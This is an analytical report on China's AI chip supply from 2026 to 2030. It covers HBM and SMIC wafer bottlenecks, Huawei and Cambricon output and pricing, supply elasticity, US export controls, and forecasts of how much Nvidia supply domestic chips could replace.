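In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every advanced die SMIC could produce. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected 250,000 to 300,000.

Making 5 million chips isn't realistic. At the 18% yield calculated earlier for the 910C's die, it would take about 60,000 wafers a month, which is all the advanced capacity they expected SMIC to have, leaving none for phones or other designers. But even a third of those wafers would be enough for about 1.4 million finished 910Cs, roughly five times what they thought Chinese HBM could support, so their conclusion about memory doesn't depend on SMIC making 5 million chips.

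They also noted that China had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls in trade talks, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. That suggests Chinese officials thought memory was the more urgent problem, although they may have asked for what they had some chance of getting.

The forecast has held up less well. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but it shipped 572,000 in the first half alone, according to IDC. Leftover or smuggled memory may explain part of this, but Huawei also planned 750,000 950PRs, which probably need no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models. They may be right about what such chips can do, but an HBM shortage limits the number of accelerators much less when half of them don't use HBM.

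Epoch AI also calls HBM the main bottleneck, but this is only partly independent support because its model uses SemiAnalysis's wafer numbers for CXMT and assumes that HBM will limit Ascend production through 2028. Epoch AI says its totals would be upper bounds if processor dies or packaging ran short first.

Liang and Li called SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design, but they didn't compare it with HBM. They also covered 15 chipmakers, while Patel and colleagues covered Huawei, so the two articles don't really contradict each other.

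Smaller designers appear to have more trouble getting wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC would have to adjust its commitments to other important customers to give Cambricon more wafers, and memory is a further problem. *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), a contributor's column in 钛媒体, says Huawei has 43% of SMIC's N+2 capacity and Cambricon 9% to 11%, and describes a start-up whose finished design kept slipping down the queue. The column's numbers are unreliable, since it also gives Huawei 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, which is 21%. It identifies the start-up's chief executive only by a pseudonym. The general pattern is still believable, because Huawei has worked closely with SMIC on these processes for years.

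Even if the smaller firms could get enough wafers, they would still need memory. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices along with Huawei in the summer of 2026. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, links the increases to the soaring cost of HBM. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, concludes that China can't make enough logic or memory chips of the quality it needs.

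China's total output also depends on how SMIC divides its wafers. If Huawei is storing dies because it lacks HBM while Cambricon waits for wafers, giving Cambricon some of Huawei's wafers would produce more accelerators, as long as Cambricon has memory for them.

### A new demand on SMIC

The case for HBM as the limiting shortage was stronger in 2025, when Patel and colleagues could assume TSMC would keep making phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes that less certain. Before then, Chinese companies could have ordinary commercial chips made abroad at 16 nanometres and below if the foundry or an approved packaging firm certified that each had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule ended that route, according to the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报 (*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, 2026). New designs now need a licence unless the US government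 has already classified them as uncontrolled. The change affects chips for phones, cars and optical networks as well as AI. The newspaper also cites market reports that TSMC has suspended the affected orders, but TSMC had not responded to its questions.

Shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on the day the rule took effect, and MetaX's fell almost 15%, although Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX said their operations were normal.

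If SMIC took over making 20 million phone processors a year of the size used earlier, they would need about 5,200 wafers a month, which could otherwise produce 1.2 million finished Ascend 950s a year. The actual effect may be much smaller, because phone companies can buy finished processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek instead of using their own designs, and the US government may license some orders. Chips designed for 16 or 14 nanometres also don't have to use the same lines as Ascends.

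SMIC doesn't seem to have much room for new customers. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That figure covers all its processes, so its 7-nanometre lines could be busier or less busy than the average.

### What separates Huawei from Nvidia

Epoch AI compares the computing power Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM with Nvidia's total output. It splits the gap into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each company pairs with a gigabyte of HBM. The amount of usable HBM depends on how many wafers go to HBM and how much functioning memory ends up in finished chips.

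| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total computing power** | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | 71 times | 32 times |

Multiplying the factors gives 197 (73 × 2.7) and 99 (11 × 9). The 2026 gap is much larger than the 25-fold gap in Epoch AI's full forecast because it excludes the 950PR and every Ascend chip with foreign HBM.

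Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main problem starts to shift from memory supply to chip performance by 2028. Because the factors behind the gap multiply, logarithms are a fair way to divide it among them. On that basis, usable HBM accounts for 81% of the gap in 2026 and 52% in 2028, so memory would still matter slightly more.

Part of the change in computing power per gigabyte comes from Huawei's own designs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026 and the Ascend 960 in 2028. The 960 is supposed to have twice the computing power of the 950 and twice the memory of the 144 GB version, so it would have a third less computing power per gigabyte than the 96 GB version. That accounts for a factor of 1.5 in an increase of about 3.3, and the rest comes from Nvidia's newer chips.

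The estimate for Nvidia is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory. If Nvidia used 192 GB instead and kept the same speed, the ratio would be closer to 12 than 9. Nvidia could then make more chips from the same amount of HBM.

### When processor dies could become the limit

Huawei could also pair each gigabyte of HBM with more computing power. That would use the HBM more efficiently, but Epoch AI points out that each chip would need more processor silicon, so SMIC's production could become the limit.

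The middle case for 2027 shows how quickly this could happen. It has 4.2 million working processor dies and enough HBM for 1.1 million chips with 96 GB each. The table varies the number of dies per chip but keeps the memory the same.

| Processor dies per chip | Dies are enough for | HBM is enough for | Finished chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 890,000 | 450,000 |
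| 4 | 1.05 million | 1.1 million | 840,000 | 850,000 |
| 6 | 700,000 | 1.1 million | 560,000 | 850,000 |

Going from two dies per package to four nearly doubles total computing power, because Huawei can use dies that would otherwise have no memory. Increasing the number to six adds nothing, since four already uses SMIC's whole supply. In practice, six would probably provide less computing power than four, because larger packages fail more often.

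A four-die chip would also have no more memory bandwidth than the 950DT, so it would be useful for prefill and some training but would not generate text any faster. Huawei may therefore prefer to keep more memory on each chip, even if this lowers its total output in H100-equivalents.

SMIC's processor dies could replace memory as the limit by 2028, even if chip designs stay the same. If CXMT follows SemiAnalysis's forecast and Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM, an HBM yield of 25% would provide enough memory for about 1.9 million chips like the 950DT. The 7,000 SMIC wafers a month in the middle case would provide enough dies for 2.1 million, so dies would become the scarcer part once the HBM yield passed about 27%. If Huawei made only 960s, that threshold would rise to about 40%, because each 960 would need three times the memory of a 96 GB 950DT but only roughly twice the processor silicon.

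SMIC could also give Huawei more wafers. At a 50% HBM yield, Huawei would need about 13,000 wafers a month to put all the memory into chips like the 950DT. That is 16% of the 80,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027, but it would be most of the advanced output Nikkei reported for all of China in early 2026. When dies become the limit therefore depends heavily on which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right.

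CXMT could delay the change by making less HBM than SemiAnalysis expects. Its prospectus lists no HBM project among the uses for the 29.5 billion yuan the company planned to raise. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary memory provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Foreign suppliers are unlikely to make up the difference. Wang and colleagues think the worldwide shortage makes Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron even less willing to risk breaking export rules for Chinese customers.

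SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects memory supply and demand to balance in the middle or at the end of 2028 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). He was talking about memory in general, but if ordinary memory becomes less profitable then, CXMT will have more reason to switch wafers to HBM, and Huawei will need more dies to go with it.

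SMIC would have to prepare for that well in advance. Zhao also said some equipment now takes more than 24 months to arrive, so a machine ordered in November 2026 might not reach the factory until the end of 2028. For most of 2028, SMIC would have to supply any extra Ascend dies by using tools it has already ordered, improving its yield, or making fewer chips for other customers.

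## Do higher prices and lost imports bring more chips?

Chinese chipmakers raised accelerator prices by 20% to 50% in the summer of 2026, but there is little sign that the increases led Huawei or Cambricon to make many more chips. In October the makers still couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output, according to Reuters' sources, cited by Popa. Higher prices should matter more over several years, because they help pay for new factories, but executives at Huawei and SMIC think computing chips could stay scarce beyond mid-2028.

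### The price rises

Three unnamed people gave Reuters these figures in September. The table's July range for the 950DT is calculated back from the size of the rise.

| Product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 167,000–208,000 yuan in July | above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | above 80,000 yuan | about 33% |
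| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | above 110,000 yuan | about 22% |
| Cambricon 690 | no figure | no figure | 20–30% since July |
| MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX chips | no figure | no figure | "similar" |

Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) shows that the biggest rise is in quotes for a chip that customers couldn't buy yet. Cambricon hadn't formally launched the 690 either, although a broker cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* thought it had been in mass production since early 2026. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any price increase, which doesn't rule out higher quotes to individual customers.

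Higher prices encourage production only if they rise by more than costs, and HBM had also become much more expensive. Huawei's quote for a 950DT rose by $6,200 to $12,400. Each chip takes five HBM stacks, counting packaging losses, so the whole increase would be used up if the price of a stack rose by $1,240 to $2,480. The Shenzhen broker's price for smuggled HBM3E went from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in roughly a year. Huawei may therefore earn no more on an extra 950DT than before.

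The new price at least makes smuggled memory affordable. After paying about $20,000 for the memory in one 950DT, Huawei would have about $17,000 left for everything else.

The prices also help explain the earlier puzzle about Huawei's revenue. At January prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's forecast would bring in about $12.5 billion, close to the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expected for 2026. Huawei's forecast probably left out most of the 950DTs.

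Buyers would take many more chips than Huawei can make. Eric Xu told reporters in September that Huawei supplies as many as it can produce and wants its suppliers to expand faster (梁, 2026, *华为轮值董事长*, on the Chinese technology site Huxiu). He also said that Huawei had not yet put many 950PRs on the market, so most of the 572,000 Ascends it shipped in the first half of 2026 were probably older models, which need foreign HBM.

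At the same event, Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, predicted that China would have six or seven labs training very large models within two years. He thought each would need a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, compared with 890,000 950DTs in the middle case for 2027.

Liao and Xu have an interest in describing demand as strong. But Zhang Mingxing, a Tsinghua University professor and co-founder of a company that sells AI computing services, uses the chips and describes demand similarly. He said that customers use practically every domestic chip that comes out, according to 金融界's *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增，章明星称“国产芯片不愁卖”* (2026).

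The shortage has already changed who gets the chips. In June, Iluvatar CoreX expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance during the year. By September it had raised that forecast to 100,000, partly by giving ByteDance chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance would get up to 50,000 more chips than planned, but China's total supply would grow by less.

### What SMIC and CXMT sold at higher prices

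Accelerator makers rarely publish prices and quantities separately. For two of their suppliers, SMIC and CXMT, we have changes in both.

SMIC's average price per wafer rose 5.7% in the second quarter of 2026 and its shipments rose 14.4%, according to 第一财经's *中芯国际赵海军：二季度晶圆平均销售单价环比提升5.7%* (2026). SMIC planned to charge more, and James notes that it told customers to expect "fairer pricing". Reuters' *El fabricante chino de chips Smic sube los precios* (2026) attributes the price increases to strong demand from AI.

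SMIC can't have raised production fast enough for its supply elasticity to be as high as 2.5 (14.4 divided by 5.7). It added capacity for 8,000 300-millimetre wafers a month, less than 2% of its total, and the share of capacity in use rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 93.7%. Together, those changes allow just over 2% more wafers.

Most of the other shipments probably came from wafers that SMIC had already made or started. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that customers had asked for earlier deliveries and also needed more chips for AI systems. If the ratio is calculated with production growth, which was just over 2%, it falls to about 0.4. Even that probably overstates the elasticity, since SMIC must have ordered the tools for its new capacity well before the price rise. The average price also covers all of SMIC's processes, so it can rise when customers buy more expensive kinds of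 wafer.

CXMT's memory prices rose much more, by 57% in the first quarter of 2026, while its shipments rose 11%, a ratio of 0.19. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, up 613% from a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT's chief executive attributed the growth to higher capacity, faster progress in its factories and higher prices.

If CXMT sold 50% more memory than a year earlier, which is probably generous, its average price must have been 4.75 times as high, and the ratio of volume growth to price growth would be 0.13. Nearly all of this was ordinary memory, which CXMT has made for years and which doesn't need stacking. It would be surprising if HBM output responded faster to higher prices.

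### Cambricon's accounts

Cambricon is a useful case because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells almost only data-centre accelerators. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.53 billion yuan, up 104% from a year earlier but only 13.5% from the previous quarter. Most of the annual growth had happened by the spring, and revenue rose 22% from the first quarter to the third.

China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), summarising the business magazine Caixin, links Cambricon's second-quarter slowdown to supply constraints and stronger competition. The company's purchases did not slow in the same way.

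| Billion yuan | End of 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.94 | 4.50 | 8.25 | 11.67 |
| Prepayments to suppliers | 0.75 | no figure | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| Revenue in the quarter | no figure | 2.89 | 3.11 | 3.53 |

If Cambricon's gross margin stayed at its second-quarter level of 56%, the goods it sold in the third quarter cost about 1.55 billion yuan. Its inventory also grew by 3.42 billion yuan, so it took in roughly 5 billion yuan of materials and processing, more than three times what it used for sales. By September it had enough stock, measured at cost, for seven and a half quarters at the current pace of sales.

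Cambricon financed much of the build-up with short-term notes to its suppliers, which rose from 0.35 billion to 4.97 billion yuan in nine months. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets the figures as an effort to lock in production capacity.

One explanation for the inventory is that Cambricon has processor dies but not enough HBM. In June its stock was mostly raw materials and goods at outside processing firms, with very few finished products, according to a broker's note in 中财网's *寒武纪业绩暴增超100% 供应链备货支撑算力放量* (2026). A lack of customers is therefore an unlikely explanation. Morgan Stanley's checks with suppliers found that Cambricon had delivered less than expected, possibly because of memory supply or delays in expanding production, according to Caixin's *寒武纪上半年净利润同比翻倍 营收增速逐季放缓* (2026).

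But a company preparing to launch a new chip would also have a lot of unfinished stock. Another broker's note, in 中财网's *寒武纪存货82亿大增 AI算力H2业绩确定性高* (2026), describes the inventory as preparation for later sales. Cambricon's revenue targets support this. It aims for 13.5 billion yuan in 2026 and at least 100 billion over 2026 to 2028, which leaves at least 86.5 billion for the last two years, or about 43 billion a year.

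At a 56% margin, September's inventory would be enough for about 26.5 billion yuan of sales if it contained all the necessary parts. The two brokers forecast 2027 revenue of 28 billion and 31.5 billion yuan. The inventory looks fairly normal compared with those forecasts, though enormous compared with this year's sales.

Cambricon also has reason to buy early. It depends on outside factories and is on the US Entity List, so it could lose a supplier at short notice. Its customers, however, have paid very little in advance, and their prepayments fell from 188 million yuan in June to 141 million in September. Chairman Chen Tianshi reportedly told investors that the company buys according to both orders and forecasts, but he didn't say how much of the stock had a confirmed buyer.

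Some of the materials are getting old. Cambricon wrote down 0.5 billion yuan of inventory in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of materials it had stockpiled earlier. Old materials can explain only a small part of the total, because inventory was 4.5 billion yuan at the end of March and at least 7.2 billion yuan of the September figure was therefore added later.

The most likely explanation is both scarce memory and preparation for a much bigger 2027. The accounts can't show how much each contributes, because they don't list HBM and processor dies separately. The total is also in yuan, so if Cambricon bought HBM at grey-market prices, part of the increase comes from higher prices rather than more memory.

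Fourth-quarter revenue may not settle the question either. Cambricon needs about 3.97 billion yuan that quarter to reach its 2026 target, only 13% more than its third-quarter revenue. It could earn that and still hold most of the inventory.

Smaller companies grew faster. Moore Threads' revenue rose 55% from the previous quarter to 1.55 billion yuan, adding more revenue than Cambricon did. MetaX took in 1.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Price rises of 20% to 50% can't alone explain an increase that large, so MetaX almost certainly shipped more chips, though from a low base.

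### Why the accounts don't give an elasticity

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and Cambricon publishes neither. The table uses invented average price rises to show what the company's 13.5% quarterly revenue growth would imply for shipments. The last column assumes that shipments would have grown 5% without any price rise.

| Rise in average price | Change in chips sold | Elasticity if price caused all the growth | Elasticity if 5% would have happened anyway |
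|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +11.3% | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 5% | +8.1% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10% | +3.2% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 20% | −5.4% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The same revenue is consistent with supply that responds strongly to price or not at all. The negative numbers would mean that something other than the higher price, such as a memory shortage, reduced Cambricon's production while the price was rising.

Cambricon says its gross margin is stable, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. If its prices rose, its costs per chip probably rose by about the same percentage, and buyers paid more partly because Cambricon's suppliers charged more.

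The summer price rises also came too late to affect how many wafers SMIC started for the chips Cambricon sold between July and September. If a Cambricon chip takes five months from wafer to finished product, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's chips, SMIC started those wafers in about February to April or earlier.

Another approach is to ask which inputs a higher price could increase. As an illustration, the next table assumes that accelerator prices rise 30% above costs and compares two invented responses with Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends a year.

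| Response | Time needed | Extra chips a year | Change in output | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers can only sell existing stock | less than half a year | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Smuggled HBM doubles | about half a year | 80,000 | 5% | 0.2 |
| SMIC moves 1,000 wafers a month from phone processors to 950PRs | about a year | 240,000 | 16% | 0.5 |

Even doubling the amount of smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output only slightly. Moving wafers from phone processors to 950PRs (the last row) has a larger effect because 950PRs probably don't need HBM and SMIC already has the wafers. The 950PR's price gives SMIC and Huawei a reason to move them. At the January price, a 950PR brought in about $560 for each phone processor given up, and by September this had risen to about $745.

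But all the extra chips in that row would be 950PRs, so the elasticity could be 0.5 for all Ascends combined and still be almost zero for the 950DT.

### Paying for factories and waiting for tools

Over several years, higher prices can pay for new production lines. CXMT no longer seems short of money. 第一财经 reported that the company expected a profit of more than 130 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026. That is over four times what it had planned to raise by listing its shares, and about ten times the $2 billion that Patel and colleagues say the state chip fund invested in it. CXMT has also signed long-term supply agreements with several large customers, which give it some assurance that they will buy what new factories produce.

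But the ordinary memory prices that made CXMT rich also make HBM less attractive. If CXMT's capacity is growing as SemiAnalysis expects and its HBM yield is 25%, the price per HBM stack needed to match revenue from ordinary memory rose to about $1,100 in the third quarter.

SMIC is spending heavily too. *芯片涨价函满天飞，晶圆厂先成大赢家？* (芯师爷, 2026) reports that its capital spending was $1.84 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 17.5% from the first, as it expanded in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin. That was about 61% of revenue. The 5.7% price rise brought in only about $160 million in the quarter, or 9% of capital spending. Net profit nearly tripled to $479 million, partly thanks to a one-off gain at a subsidiary, but was still only about a quarter of capital spending. So SMIC's investment depends much more on long-term plans and access to finance than on a few months of higher prices.

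State funding makes it easier to build during a shortage. A private chipmaker might hesitate because prices could collapse by the time its factory opened. 芯师爷 warns of such a collapse because many Chinese companies have been adding 300-millimetre capacity since 2024. Hefei's support for CXMT through years of losses suggests that public investors are less easily put off.

Nobody can build the factories quickly, however much money they have. Zhang Mingxing points out that a new production line takes years, while demand for computing can grow from one week to the next. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has said that construction, skilled labour and energy infrastructure limit how fast memory makers can expand. Some of SMIC's tools now take more than two years to arrive.

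Zhang expects relief in 2028 or 2029, when new lines start production. Zhao told reporters in November that the industry expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Ma reports that Zhao thought computing chips might remain scarce even after memory supply recovered. Xu expects the world market to balance in about 2029 and China's perhaps later. If they are right, a price rise in 2026 will affect output mainly from 2028 onwards.

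### Do the controls speed up China's investment?

Some people think the US controls will backfire because Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy domestic ones. Huawei and its Chinese rivals then gain customers they might not have won otherwise, and can spend the revenue on better designs and more capacity.

Cambricon first earned most of its money by licensing designs, mainly to Huawei, and then relied on government computing projects until 2023. The big internet companies became important customers from 2024, after the US had restricted Nvidia's sales, according to *寒武纪：上半年暴赚23亿，下半年看交付* (金, 2026). Cambricon's research spending has grown with its sales and was 74% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The server chipmaker Hygon says the market, rather than government policy, now drives the switch to Chinese chips.

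Xu argues that China can't depend on a seller who may offer it a chip one day and refuse the next, so it should make its own chips even if they are worse. On this view, relaxing the controls wouldn't reduce Chinese investment much, because buyers would expect the controls to return. The US restricted H20 sales in 2025 and allowed them again within about three months, which must have strengthened that expectation.

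The usual reply is that China had already decided to build its own chip industry. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and Hefei was supporting CXMT long before the United States restricted HBM. China has also blocked many H200s that the United States was willing to license, so some of the protected demand for Huawei's chips comes from China's own policy.

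Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that China will keep replacing foreign chips whether Washington tightens its controls or eases them. He meant this as a sign of strength, but if he is right, tighter controls don't cause much additional investment, which contradicts the argument that they backfire.

CXMT's profits are a huge source of money for Chinese memory production, but they come mainly from a worldwide shortage, so CXMT would probably have earned most of them without any US controls. Ma also cites the 111% rise in China's chip exports, to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, as a sign of technical progress. But memory prices soared that year, so a rise in dollar value is weak evidence of how many more chips China made.

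Tool controls also limit how much domestic output rises when imports are lost. Suppose the loss of imports raises accelerator prices by 30% (all figures are invented). With free access to tools, the long-run elasticity of supply might be 1, and output would eventually rise 30%. If tool controls cut the elasticity to 0.3, output would rise only 9%. Domestic investment could rise in both cases, but it would add far fewer chips in the second.

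Tool controls may weaken over time because they also give Chinese toolmakers customers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, showed a model of a new machine in November 2026. It said several units had run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory factories and had helped make more than 10 million wafers. These are dry machines, without the film of water that lets SMIC's best scanners print finer lines. They can't replace those scanners on the most difficult layers, but they could take over some of the coarser ones, freeing the imported machines for the rest.

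Company accounts can't settle the argument, because they don't show what China would have invested without the controls. Even for HBM, the effect of the controls is hard to isolate. The restriction began in December 2024, and by October 2026 CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, but XMC had started its HBM project around 2024, when the US government was already signalling that controls were coming. Chinese firms may have been responding to the warning, or they may have wanted a share of a fast-growing market anyway. The effect of the tool controls is easier to trace, because they cover equipment for making the memory dies, the stage where CXMT seems to lose most of its output.

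## How much of the denied foreign supply could domestic chips replace by 2030?

Huawei's forecast output for 2026 has almost six times the raw computing power of a year's supply of the weakened Nvidia chips that China used to buy. But it would replace less than 20% of the computing power that Chinese companies would probably buy from Nvidia if there were no export controls. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, that share would fall to about 5% in 2028. By 2030 it might be between 10% and 40%, if CXMT keeps expanding and Huawei's designs get much more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory.

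### Which foreign chips?

The easiest target for domestic chips is the H20, which Nvidia sold to China until April 2025. The usual figure for 2024 sales is a million, which began as a forecast. In July 2024, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion* (Qian, 2024) reported that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million that year. IEEE ComSoc carried a later Bloomberg article that gave a million as an estimate of actual sales. That figure looks about right, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had bought 1,495,352 H20s by April 2025. If a million of those were sold in 2024, about half a million would have been sold in the first months of 2025.

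ChinaTalk counts those H20s as 223,658 H100-equivalents, or 0.15 each. At that rate, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, compared with the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI forecasts for Huawei in 2026.

This flatters Huawei, because the H20 combines a slow processor with fast memory. Its bandwidth is 4 TB/s, the same as a 950DT's, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Huawei's 910B had more than twice the H20's rated processing performance, but SemiAnalysis judged the H20 faster in practice because of its memory, according to TechPowerUp. A million H20s have a combined bandwidth of 4 million TB/s. The Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast come to slightly less:

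(750,000 × 1.6) + (430,000 × 3.2) + (320,000 × 4) ≈ 3.86 million TB/s.

For generating text, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would replace roughly one year's supply of H20s. The ones that don't use foreign HBM would replace about half a year's supply.

The H20 existed only because of the controls, so the denied supply is better estimated from what Chinese companies would buy if Nvidia could sell them anything. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says Nvidia got 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

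That is a rough guess. American cloud companies now invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire, so China's share of an open market might be smaller today, though McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. Nvidia also couldn't have made several million extra chips at short notice, so some of China's purchases would have displaced other customers' orders.

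The table adds two cases in between. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million H200s, and McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells three million. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 but more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 TB/s.

| Foreign supply in one year | H100-equivalents | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of it, by computing power | By memory bandwidth |
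|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 590% | 96% |
| 1 million H200s | 1 million | 88% | 80% |
| 3 million H200s | 3 million | 29% | 27% |
| 20–25% of Nvidia's 2026 output | 4.6–5.8 million | 15–19% | 22–28% |
| All of Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 3.8% | about 5.5% |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so including other Chinese makers would raise each of these percentages by about a quarter.

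The last row helps compare China with the United States, but it is a poor measure of how much of the denied supply domestic chips could replace, because China would never have bought everything Nvidia made.

### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2028

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. The two forecasts count different chips, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how Huawei's position changes. The 2026 forecast includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 750,000 chips without any HBM, while the 2028 forecast includes only chips with Chinese HBM.

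| | 2026, all Ascends | 2026, Chinese HBM only | 2028, Chinese HBM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 121,000 | about 1 million |
| Nvidia, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 23 million | nearly 100 million |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia | 3.8% | 0.5% | 1% |

Huawei's share doubles if we count it the same way in both years, because its output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold while Nvidia's total grows a little over fourfold.

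For 2028, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 44% of the world's HBM, down from 52% in 2026. The forecast also seems to require much better yields at CXMT. Each Ascend 960, Huawei's main chip that year, should have 288 GB of memory, or 96 memory dies. By the earlier calculation for CXMT's wafers, making a million H100-equivalents would require an overall HBM yield of about 41%, compared with 20% to 25% in late 2026.

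Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 chips to have as much bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's total. That equals about 2.3 million H20s, so by 2028 Chinese HBM alone could more than replace the H20s for generating text.

### If Huawei smuggled ten times as much

Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's.

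Epoch AI calls this volume implausible. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2028. To match Nvidia's supply, Huawei would have to smuggle nearly as much HBM as Nvidia used, or about 40% of world production. Huawei would still have only about a ninth of Nvidia's total computing power, because Nvidia's chips have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

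The memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which implies about 2.7 billion gigabytes, or 13 times the stockpile China built before the December 2024 control. At the $4,000 the Shenzhen broker quoted for a unit of HBM3E, and assuming 24 GB per unit, the same memory would cost more than $400 billion.

Huawei would also need about 91,000 SMIC wafers a month to make the processors for 11 million H100-equivalents, if a 960 takes four dies of the 950's size and yields are as assumed earlier. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027 for all its customers. Processor dies would therefore run short before smuggling reached 11%.

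Smaller amounts of memory matter less than they did in 2026, because each 960 needs three times as much as the chips of that year. The smuggled memory that Epoch AI tentatively assumes would supply 80,000 chips in 2026 would be enough for only about 27,000 of the 960s.

### The optimistic case for 2030

In Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. By the end of that year, Chinese memory makers would start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times the number of HBM wafers expected at the end of 2026. Even then, Nvidia's 2028 output would be about seven times Huawei's 2030 output.

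Huawei would make only one accelerator, the Ascend 980, and nobody outside the company knows its specifications. Epoch AI assumes it will have four times the speed of the 960 and a third more memory, 384 GB. It would then have three times as much computing power per gigabyte. At the 960's ratio, the same total memory supply would give Huawei only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

The 980 would need far more silicon than the 950, because it would have eight times the computing power and SMIC's next process, N+4, is only about 20% denser. At current defect rates, and without a more efficient design, Huawei would need roughly 82,000 to 124,000 wafers a month. China would have to roughly meet the target Nikkei reported, 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and give nearly all of them to Huawei, or go well beyond that target.

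The next table scales Epoch AI's result to lower forecasts of HBM capacity. It assumes that an unrestricted China would buy 22.5% of Nvidia's output, the middle of McGuire's range.

| HBM wafers per month at the end of 2030 | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Share of unrestricted purchases if Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level | Share if Nvidia's output doubles after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
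| 210,000 (CXMT keeps adding capacity at its 2028 pace) | 4–6 million | 19–28% | 9–14% |
| 300,000 (CXMT has ten times its 2026 capacity) | 6–9 million | 27–40% | 13–20% |
| 600,000 (Epoch AI's optimistic case) | 12–18 million | 53–80% | 27–40% |

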